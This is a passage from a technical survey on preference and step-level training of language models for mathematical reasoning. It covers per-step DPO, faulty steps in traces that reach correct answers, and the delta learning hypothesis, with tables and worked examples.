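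| Liu and colleagues | SFT on synthetic traces | No | DPO: gains for all ten models |
| Lahlou and colleagues | SFT on the same steps | No, but they tuned the number of epochs on a smaller model | DPO with random digits: +3.5 on GSM8K |
| Chia and colleagues | Rejection fine-tuning, with fewer correct continuations | No | At least +3.1 on GSM8K for Mistral-7B |
| Ganguly and colleagues | More SFT after the first stage | Yes, by computation | DPO: +1.2 in average accuracy, −0.1 in problems solved on all four attempts |
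| Erfanian and colleagues | SFT on the same chosen code | Not needed, as SFT was not a first stage for ORPO | ORPO: +1.0 and +0.7 on Delulu; DPO: −45.4 and −37.5 |

The smallest gains come from the two studies with the closest controls. REDI fits this pattern, with a gain of 2.5 points over SFT with similar compute. The main counterexample is the study by Pang and colleagues, where the first round of DPO with an SFT term beat SFT on the chosen traces by 7.9 points on GSM8K, starting from the same model. Their pairs came from the model's own samples, whereas those in the REDI, formal-reasoning and code-completion studies came from other sources. The smaller gains could therefore reflect off-policy data as well as better controls.

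The control missing from the multi-table study would take little compute, since it needs 480 more SFT updates per model and the original experiments ran on a single GPU. These updates would use the same learning-rate schedule and trainable layers as the CPO stage.

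## Faulty steps in traces that reach the right answer

Most experiments so far sort traces by their final answers, so some traces labelled as good contain wrong steps. Setlur and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model to repeat those steps, and that contrastive training can correct this, but only if it identifies the step where a solution went wrong.

### How SFT learns a faulty step

A trace in their appendix passes the answer check despite a faulty step. Karen's tote bag weighs 8 pounds. Kevin's briefcase weighs half as much as the tote when empty and twice as much when full, and his papers make up a sixth of the weight of its contents. The task is to find how much more his laptop weighs than the tote. The full briefcase weighs 16 pounds, so the contents weigh 16 − 4 = 12. The trace instead gives the full weight as 8 + 4 = 12. Because 12 happens to be the weight of the contents, the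 remaining steps still lead to the right answer, 2 pounds.

SFT on this trace makes "8 + 4 = 12" more likely, and makes the valid next step, dividing 12 by 6, more likely after it. Setlur and colleagues call this second effect causal confusion, a term from research on imitation learning. The model learns to rely on the faulty step to produce the valid one, although the two merely appear together. If the full briefcase weighed three times as much as the tote, the contents would weigh 20 pounds, but adding 8 and 4 would still give 12.

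### How often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning

Estimates of how often correct answers contain faulty reasoning depend on the task, the model and the definition of a fault. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check three other models' solutions to mathematics problems, and found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of those with correct answers. When they trained one model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of faulty traces among its correct answers stayed at around 30%.

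Language models are unreliable at finding faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people review solutions step by step and found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting the same faults. In the human reviews, faulty reasoning was more common on harder problems. The reviews also showed that, on competition problems, a general model with 70 billion parameters used faulty reasoning in a larger share of its correct answers than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion did.

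Recent models still reach some correct answers through faulty steps. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested eleven models on difficult science and mathematics problems and looked for invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking only that it fits. A panel of language models flagged a shortcut in 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's correct answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% on easy problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

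Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified but wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. At those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut, so many of the figures for individual models could be too high. Shortcuts also don't always involve a false step. In one flagged solution, a model found six consecutive primes with a given product by estimating their size and testing nearby numbers. This is valid because a number has only one prime factorisation.

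Training that rewards only final answers can still produce traces with few faults. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined 1,768 correct solutions to logic problems from a model trained this way. About 94.6% of the steps were logically valid, and in 89.4% of the solutions the answer followed from earlier steps.

### Scaling up correct traces

Setlur and colleagues first measured how much a model gains from more correct traces. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote and solved new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH. The researchers then ran SFT on DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B with increasing amounts of this data. Test error fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic examples.

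Doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH, so a 60% error rate on MATH would fall to 58%. At these rates, halving the error rate would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and a million times as much on MATH.

With rejection fine-tuning on up to four of its own correct traces per problem, DeepSeek-Math-7B did as well as it would have after SFT on twice as many synthetic problems. Even with one self-generated trace per problem, rejection fine-tuning beat SFT on the stronger models' solutions by more than 1%. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the higher probability that the original pretrained model already gave the self-generated traces, which should mean that training on them requires less memorisation.

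When the researchers fixed the set at 8,000 or 16,000 problems and increased the number of self-generated traces from 10,000 to 50,000, the test error eventually levelled off, and on GSM8K it rose. They attribute this to faulty steps in traces that passed the answer check.

### Deliberately inserted faulty steps

To test that explanation, the researchers inserted more faulty steps at random points in correct traces. They took these steps from wrong traces, choosing ones from which the SFT model seldom recovered. For example, they added the meaningless statement "Keven is 2 pounds" to the Karen trace. Every trace still ended with the right answer. A model trained on the altered traces did worse than the SFT model that had generated the original traces, and it often wrote more steps of the same faulty kind.

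This experiment shows that faulty steps can do harm, at least in large numbers. It does not show that natural mistakes caused the error to level off, because random insertions interrupt a solution more abruptly than most natural mistakes do.

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. A model produces many correct traces for easy problems and few for hard ones, so the training data it generates contains too few hard examples. In their experiments on GSM8K, repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning stopped helping after the third round. Adding the dataset's own solution for every problem the model had failed to solve gave better results, even though the faulty traces remained. The same imbalance probably affected Setlur and colleagues' experiment, because sampling until a dataset reaches 50,000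 correct traces favours problems the model solves often.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, measured the effect of SFT on the reasoning steps themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,356 traces from a stronger model, most of which had passed an answer check. The table shows results on medical exam questions, in per cent. The first row uses the most common answer among 64 attempts, and a language model judged the steps.

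| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Steps with a factual error, where both models answered correctly | 22.1 | 37.5 |

Two clinical experts who reviewed 450 steps without knowing their source also found that the error rate rose, by about 13 percentage points. Mistakes copied from the stronger model cannot explain most of this increase, since only 17.3% of that model's steps contained errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model learned to imitate the form of an expert explanation without the knowledge behind it. The result depends on the starting model, as SFT reduced the error rate of the weaker Mistral-7B.

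### Q-values and advantages

An answer check gives one verdict on a whole trace. To judge a single step, Setlur and colleagues use two quantities from reinforcement learning. The Q-value of a step is the probability of reaching the right answer if a model continues from that point:

$$Q(x, y_{1:i-1};\, y_i) = \Pr\big(\text{right final answer} \mid x,\, y_{1:i}\big)$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ is the trace up to and including step $i$. The advantage of a step is the change in this probability when the model adds the step:

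$$A(x, y_{1:i-1};\, y_i) = Q(x, y_{1:i-1};\, y_i) - Q(x, y_{1:i-2};\, y_{i-1})$$

In one example from the paper, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much. The problem is to find how much more she needs. The model's trace reaches the right answer, $5, but includes an irrelevant calculation. The table adds invented Q-values, starting from a 0.70 chance of success before the first step.

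| Step | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The gifts come to 15 + 30 = 45. | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| The total Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200. | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Betty needs 100 ÷ 2 = 50 in total. | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| She still needs 50 − 45 = 5. | 1.00 | +0.10 |

SFT would raise the probability of all four steps, including the second, which is harmful according to both the advantages and the paper's estimates. Setlur and colleagues call steps with a high advantage "critical" because success depends on getting them right. The third step is critical here because it recovers from the mistake.

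### Per-step DPO

Per-step DPO uses Q-values to decide where to cut a rejected trace. Setlur and colleagues took the basic procedure from an earlier method, Self-Explore.

1. Sample wrong traces from the SFT model. They used eight per problem.
2. After each step in a wrong trace, sample five completions. Give the step a score of 1 if any completion reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.
3. Find the first step with the lowest score, known as the "first pit".
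4. Cut the trace immediately after that step. The shortened trace becomes the rejected response, and a complete correct solution becomes the chosen one.
5. Run DPO on these pairs, with the SFT model as the reference.

The fuller version also applies steps 2 to 4 to correct traces. If a correct trace contains a step with a low Q-value, the trace up to that step becomes a rejected response. Most of the experiments used only the basic version, but on MATH the fuller version had a lower test error at every dataset size.

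Suppose the model answers Betty's problem incorrectly by adding the gifts correctly, stating that she needs 200 in total, and subtracting 45 to get 155. After the first step, each completion has a 0.75 chance of reaching the right answer, so all five would fail only about 0.1% of the time. After the second, the chance is 0.30, and all five would fail 17% of the time. If all five fail, the rejected response ends at "200", where the mistake occurred. Otherwise, the procedure continues to "155" and keeps the whole trace. A score based on five attempts therefore tends to identify steps from which the model almost never recovers, which may come later than the original mistake.

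The rejected response still contains the valid steps before the pit, because cutting the trace removes only the text after it. In this pair, DPO therefore pushes down the probability of "15 + 30 = 45", although the push up on the chosen solution may offset this if that solution contains a similar step.

### The equivalence theorem

Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised form of per-step DPO has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, whose objective is:

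$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\Big[\sum_i e^{A(x,\,y_{1:i-1};\,y_i)/\beta}\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\Big]$$

This is SFT on the model's own traces, right and wrong, with a separate weight for each step. Steps with a high advantage $A$ get large weights and harmful steps get small ones. The best model's probability for each next step is the SFT model's probability multiplied by $e^{A/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

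In Betty's problem, suppose that after adding the gifts, the SFT model has a 75% chance of writing the correct step, "100 ÷ 2 = 50", and a 25% chance of writing "100 × 2 = 200". If the two steps' Q-values are 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.75, as in the table, and the advantages are +0.15 and −0.45. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value the researchers used for GSM8K, the probability of the correct step rises from 75% to 96%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.9%.

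The proof follows the derivation of DPO, with the advantage of a step in place of the reward for a response. It relies on these assumptions:

- The two responses in a pair share the same opening and differ only in the next step.
- The opening and both candidate steps come from the SFT model.
- The label follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true advantages.
- Training reaches the optimum, which requires enough data and a flexible enough model.

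The practical procedure departs from the first three. It compares a complete solution with a shortened trace, uses rough estimates from five completions, and always rejects the trace that ends at the pit. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect per-step training to work, but it does not guarantee that the practical version finds the same optimum.

### The eightfold gain in data efficiency

Per-step DPO reduced the test error of both models on both benchmarks. Setlur and colleagues estimate that it was as effective as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems, and that rejection fine-tuning was as effective as SFT on twice as many. Per-step DPO also raised the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct, so the model was not simply repeating its most reliable solutions.

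This multiple is large partly because SFT gains little from extra data. Under the scaling rates above, eight times the data would cut the error by 27% on GSM8K but only 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 60% would fall to 54%. The saving is in the number of problems, not in computation, because checking eight wrong traces of six steps each takes 240 extra completions per problem.

Ordinary DPO on whole traces did not improve on SFT with the same synthetic problems, and sometimes made the model worse even after the researchers tuned $\beta$. Pairing correct and incorrect traces with the greatest edit distance between them helped, but less than per-step DPO did. According to the paper, arbitrary pairs assign the wrong credit to individual steps. DPO penalises every step in the rejected trace, including valid ones, and rewards every step in the chosen trace, including faulty ones.

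Likelihood displacement could also have contributed to the failure. The comparison did not include whole-trace DPO with an SFT term, which Pang and colleagues had found much more effective than plain DPO. The result therefore shows that locating the mistake works better than plain whole-trace DPO, but not that whole-trace training must fail.

Per-step DPO also improved the model trained on traces with deliberately inserted faults, raising its accuracy by more than 6%. This is the most direct evidence that the method can undo the effects of faulty steps in traces that reach the right answer.

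### The star-graph experiment

Setlur and colleagues used a simpler task to study how the starting model affects the result. In each problem, the model reads a description of a graph with two paths out from a central node and must give the path to a specified end node. In one example, the paths from node 8 are 8–17–14–13 and 8–3–10–1, and the target is 13. The only difficult choice is the first node after the centre, 17 or 3, because the model can then copy the remaining nodes from the description.

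The general solution is to work backwards from the target. SFT instead taught GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter model, to pick one of the two neighbours and follow that path. This gives about 50% accuracy on new graphs. With further training, the model memorised the right neighbour for each training graph, which did not help on new ones.

The researchers started per-step DPO from three points in the SFT run. At each update, they re-estimated advantages from five completions and paired the best and worst next steps that followed the same opening. This setup was much closer to the theorem's conditions than the mathematics experiments were.

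| Starting model | SFT updates | Effect of per-step DPO on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 60 | Error fell sharply |
| Early-stopped, at the lowest validation loss | 200 | Error fell sharply |
| Over-trained | 580 | Same error as continued SFT |

The difference comes from the model's behaviour on the training graphs. If it chooses between the neighbours at random, its chance of success before the choice is 0.5. The right neighbour then has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, which is a strong training signal. If it has memorised the right neighbour for 99% of training graphs, choosing correctly has an advantage of only +0.01. Five samples would include the wrong neighbour only about 5% of the time, so there is usually no mistake to learn from. (A heading in the paper describes this case as "model collapse", but the reported error was simply no better than with SFT.)

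It is less clear why the other two models learned the general solution instead of memorising the training graphs. Setlur and colleagues argue that advantages focus training on the critical choice, but this may be only part of the explanation. SFT also updates the model most strongly on tokens it is uncertain about, and once the model can copy the rest of the path, the critical choice is the main one left.

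For the same reason, the researchers generated the rejection fine-tuning data for the mathematics experiments from a model after only two epochs of SFT. The experiment suggests that preference training can start too late, although real mathematics problems rarely depend on a single choice.

### When advantage estimates reinforce a fault

A faulty step can get a high advantage if the model has learned to recover from it on the training problems. Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 before the step and 0.8 after it, because the model has memorised how the trace continues. The advantage is +0.2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the objective gives the step a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Training makes the step more common, so more completions pass through it successfully and its estimated advantage can rise again. Setlur and colleagues describe this as a downward spiral.

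Sampling more completions reduces random error in the estimates but does not remove this bias. It can also hide a bad step if the procedure accepts any step that has at least one successful completion. A second theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on the improvement over SFT, and this bound shrinks as the overestimation of advantages grows.

Even a perfectly estimated advantage measures how much a step improves the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is valid. In the Natalia problem, swapping April and May doesn't change the total, so the advantage of that step may be close to zero. A leap to a memorised answer is worse, because it can raise the chance of success to nearly 1 and so receive a large positive advantage.

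Mang and colleagues call sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation "miracle steps", and found evidence that they are partly due to memorised answers. When they made a model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. A method that scores steps only by how often they lead to the right answer would reward these jumps.

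### Contrast or location?

Unlike SFT, per-step DPO contrasts better responses with worse ones and uses sampled completions to locate mistakes. The failure of whole-trace DPO suggests that contrast alone was not enough in these experiments. To test whether locating mistakes would be enough without contrast, researchers could use the same Q-values to remove traces that reach the right answer despite faulty steps, then run SFT on the rest. Setlur and colleagues did not include this control, but their theorem suggests that it could work well, because the theorem's objective is a weighted form of SFT with no rejected responses.

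The medical study provides some evidence that better selection of training traces reduces step errors. The stronger model had seen the correct answer while writing 4.3% of the traces. Removing these traces reduced the rise in step errors from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points on a set of 500 questions, without contrastive training.

Later step-level methods vary how precisely they locate the mistake. Step-DPO, from 2024, begins with a correct partial solution and compares a correct next step with the first wrong one. GPT-4 or a person usually has to find the error. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, instead trained a reward model to score every step, then weighted each step's part of the DPO gradient by its score:

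$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

$r_i$ is the score of step $i$, between 0 and 1. High-scoring steps get more weight in the chosen solution, and low-scoring steps get more weight in the rejected one. All steps in a solution count equally when $\gamma$ is zero, and only one step in each solution counts when $\gamma$ is very large. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of $\gamma$. The table gives accuracy on MATH, in per cent.

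| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO came first in every row, but its leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points over Step-DPO could be due to chance on a test of 5,000 problems. With $\gamma$ set to 0.5, the highest-weighted step in a solution can count at most 1.65 times as much as the lowest. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain Full-Step-DPO's 35-point lead over DPO on Qwen2-7B.

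Two other features of the method may matter more. The weights in each solution add up to 1, so the method averages over steps, whereas DPO sums over them. This stops long solutions from dominating. The method also uses the reward model to select pairs, taking the highest-scoring correct solutions and the lowest-scoring wrong ones.

To save computation, Xu, Mao and colleagues trained their reward model by labelling every step in a correct solution as good and every step in a wrong solution as bad. A faulty step in a correct solution is therefore labelled good, and the model can learn that it is faulty only if similar steps appear more often in wrong solutions than in correct ones.

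Fault detection can also help without preference pairs. In reinforcement learning experiments, Ding, Zhang and colleagues gave correct answers with sound reasoning a reward of 1, correct answers with faulty reasoning 0, and wrong answers −1. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. Early in training, when most attempts fail, the average is below zero, so correct answers with faulty reasoning are still reinforced. Once most attempts succeed, the average is above zero, and these answers become less likely. This improved results on competition mathematics and science questions compared with rewards based on answers alone.

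Mang and colleagues used a reward model that grades the whole solution against criteria written for each problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one fully valid solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Both methods still make faulty traces less likely relative to sound ones, so their results show that detecting faults helps, but not how much of the gain comes from contrast.

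More recent work combines step-level training with other stages. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which creates errors from a chosen step onwards, so the location of the mistake is known. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses step-level preferences in a first stage, before teaching a model to correct itself. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts Step-DPO last, after the model has learned to choose a suitable strategy. It argues that better individual steps cannot fix a solution that takes the wrong approach.

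## The quality gap between chosen and rejected traces

Step-level methods build pairs around a single mistake. Other researchers use whole responses and study how good they need to be. SFT on solutions worse than the model's own tends to make the model worse. Contrastive training may avoid this problem because its loss depends on how two responses differ.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes a training pair with two solutions to a word problem. Dani brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, and three students are off sick. A model with 3 billion parameters counts 26 people and correctly answers that 4 cupcakes remain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters leaves out the two adults and answers 6. A stronger model may gain nothing from imitating the first solution if its own solutions are already as good. Training it to prefer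 the first solution over the second could still make it count everyone more reliably.

### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to problem $x$. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality within a pair the "delta", here the quality gap. Their hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does not help.
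2. Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

This is a claim that such pairs exist, so one dataset on which the method fails would not refute it. The stronger, practical claim is that pairing a small model's responses with those of an even smaller one usually produces useful data. Most of the conflicting evidence concerns this second claim.

The first condition also serves as a control. If SFT on the chosen responses lowers accuracy, extra training on good traces is unlikely to explain a gain from contrastive optimisation.

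### Weak responses paired with weaker ones

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from many models. They removed all responses from models ranked close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

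| Starting model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the larger model's MATH score from 43.0 to 34.6, while DPO raised it only slightly, from 43.0 to 43.9. On GSM8K, DPO raised the score from 83.7 to 83.9. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that DPO improves reasoning, and it still relied on a strong model to rank the responses.

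A second experiment removed the ranking and instead paired answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers from a 3B Llama model to the same 50,000 prompts. DPO then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers, which by construction were no better than it could already produce. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7. As a control, the researchers reversed the labels so that the 3B answers were chosen, and the average fell to 63.2.

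A gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, especially since the paper doesn't report variation across random seeds for this test. The 1.1-point difference between the two directions is more informative because both runs used the same responses, so a general benefit from DPO training would have appeared in both.

### Three bold headings against two

Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, so that they could control it exactly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 16,384 examples, then counted the headings in its responses to new prompts.

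| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two increased the number of headings it wrote from about six to 81. The two controls show that the direction of the difference caused this increase. Reversing the difference nearly eliminated headings, and removing it changed almost nothing.

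This is a huge improvement by the chosen measure, but nearly every word in the paper's sample output is bold. The model learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but not where to stop. SFT on examples with nine headings also overshot, to an average of 24.6, which simple imitation does not explain. A few responses with bold type throughout could have raised that average.

### Matching Tülu 3 without a strong teacher

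The large-scale test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the instruction-tuned stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Tülu 3's developers built their preference data from about 271,000 prompts, using responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and scores from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring alone cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to score them.

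In the next table, "source" is the score of the model that wrote the chosen responses, and "after" is the score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO. The average covers 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | GSM8K: source | GSM8K: after | MATH: source | MATH: after | Average: source | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
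| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model dataset matched the original, scoring 0.4 points higher. That lead means little because the score is the best of five random seeds, although the Tülu 3 developers also selected the best of several.

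The MATH gains do not support the hypothesis, because all three source models were better than the starting model on that benchmark. GSM8K gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 1.5B scored almost 10 points below the starting model there, yet pairing its responses with those of a 0.5B model helped raise the score from 76.0 to 79.8.

Model size was an adequate substitute for a judge in labelling the pairs. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels on the best dataset, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's original preference data. Olmo 3's developers used the recipe at scale for this successor to OLMo 2. A later section covers their results and the unwanted traits that such pairs can pass on.

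### How wide the gap needs to be

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. After DPO, accuracy rose with the gap between the paired models' average scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but once they were about as good as the trained model's own, further improvement added little. Pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B helped less than their quality gap predicted, probably because that model was so much weaker than the one being trained. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the benefit kept growing with that model's strength. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model, but Tülu-3-8B-SFT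 had already been fine-tuned on strong responses, so a second round of SFT may have had less to add.

Earlier work focused more on the chosen response. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) discards pairs whose chosen response is poor, arguing that they impede DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, and that making the rejected responses worse helps little once the contrast is sufficient. The plateau at 0.55 is consistent with the second claim. The GSM8K result with Qwen 1.5B is evidence that the quality of the chosen responses is not a strict ceiling on the trained model's performance.

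Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In these, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, and both chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, DPO may make good behaviour less likely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because other pairs, such as those with a chosen response from the 14B model and a rejected one from the 7B model, also came from two models stronger than the trained one and did no harm.

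### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The true label is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the correct set of weights. The error rate of a model with weights $\theta$ depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$:

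$$\text{error}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\big(\cos(\theta, \theta^*)\big)$$

An angle of 90 degrees gives 50% error, the same as guessing. A student with weights $\theta_0$ learns from two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, whose labels $y_c$ and $y_r$ serve as the chosen and rejected responses. The loss for each input is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

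If the teachers agree on an input, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing from it. If they disagree, the update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Averaged over all inputs, the updates point in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Training therefore moves the student in a straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ grows with the length of training. The student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher have cosines $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ with the true weights $\theta^*$. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are poor.

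Here is an invented case in four dimensions. The first coordinate is the true rule, and anything in the others is error.

| Weights | True rule | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Chosen teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Rejected teacher | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 29.5% |
| Difference, $v$ | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | – |
| Student + 0.16$v$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.13 | 80.4% |
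| Student + $v$ | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 | 74.8% |
| Student + 5$v$ | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5 | −4 | 67.0% |

The chosen teacher's labels are no more accurate than chance, so SFT on them would pull the student's accuracy towards 50%. A short step along the difference between the chosen and rejected teachers still improves the student, but a long one makes it worse because the teachers' errors build up along with the useful signal.

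Whether the first step helps depends on this condition:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0$$

$e_0$ is the error part of the student's weights after they are scaled to length 1, and $e_v$ is the error part of $v$. In the table these do not overlap, so $\kappa = 0.6 \times 0.36 = 0.216$. If the chosen teacher had the student's own error instead (a 1 under "Error 1"), $\kappa$ would be 0.216 − 0.48 = −0.264, and training would make the student worse from the start.

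The theorem states that training improves the student with high probability if $\kappa$ is positive, there are enough dimensions, the batches are large, the learning rate is small and training stops at a suitable point. A corollary shows that most pairs of unequal teachers satisfy the condition on $\kappa$ when the number of dimensions, $d$, is large, because random errors in many dimensions hardly overlap. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy it once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

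Random errors are the least realistic assumption for language models, which train on much the same text and make many of the same mistakes. Mistakes common to both teachers cancel in the difference. The dangerous mistakes are the ones the student shares with the chosen teacher but not with the rejected one. The loss also lacks DPO's reference model and the weight DPO gives each pair, which shrinks as the pair becomes well separated. The theorem explains how a model can learn from two poor teachers, but it cannot be used to predict how much a language model will gain.

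### Reasoning traces from weaker models

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on long reasoning traces. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with chosen traces from s1-7B and rejected traces from s1-3B, two models from another reasoning family. Both were much weaker than Nemotron-8B on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, s1-3B scored 4.8%, s1-7B 18.5% and Nemotron-8B 61.0%.

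One epoch of SFT on the s1-7B traces made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics, while DPO on the s1 pairs made it better. DPO on correct and incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, gave a similar improvement. No one had checked the answers in the s1 pairs, so the result supports the practical claim as well as the hypothesis.

In a further test, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on preference pairs for the GSM8K training problems, using three pairs of weaker models. The table gives average accuracy on MATH, GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

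| Source of pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B over 1B | 73.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B over 1.5B | 77.2 |

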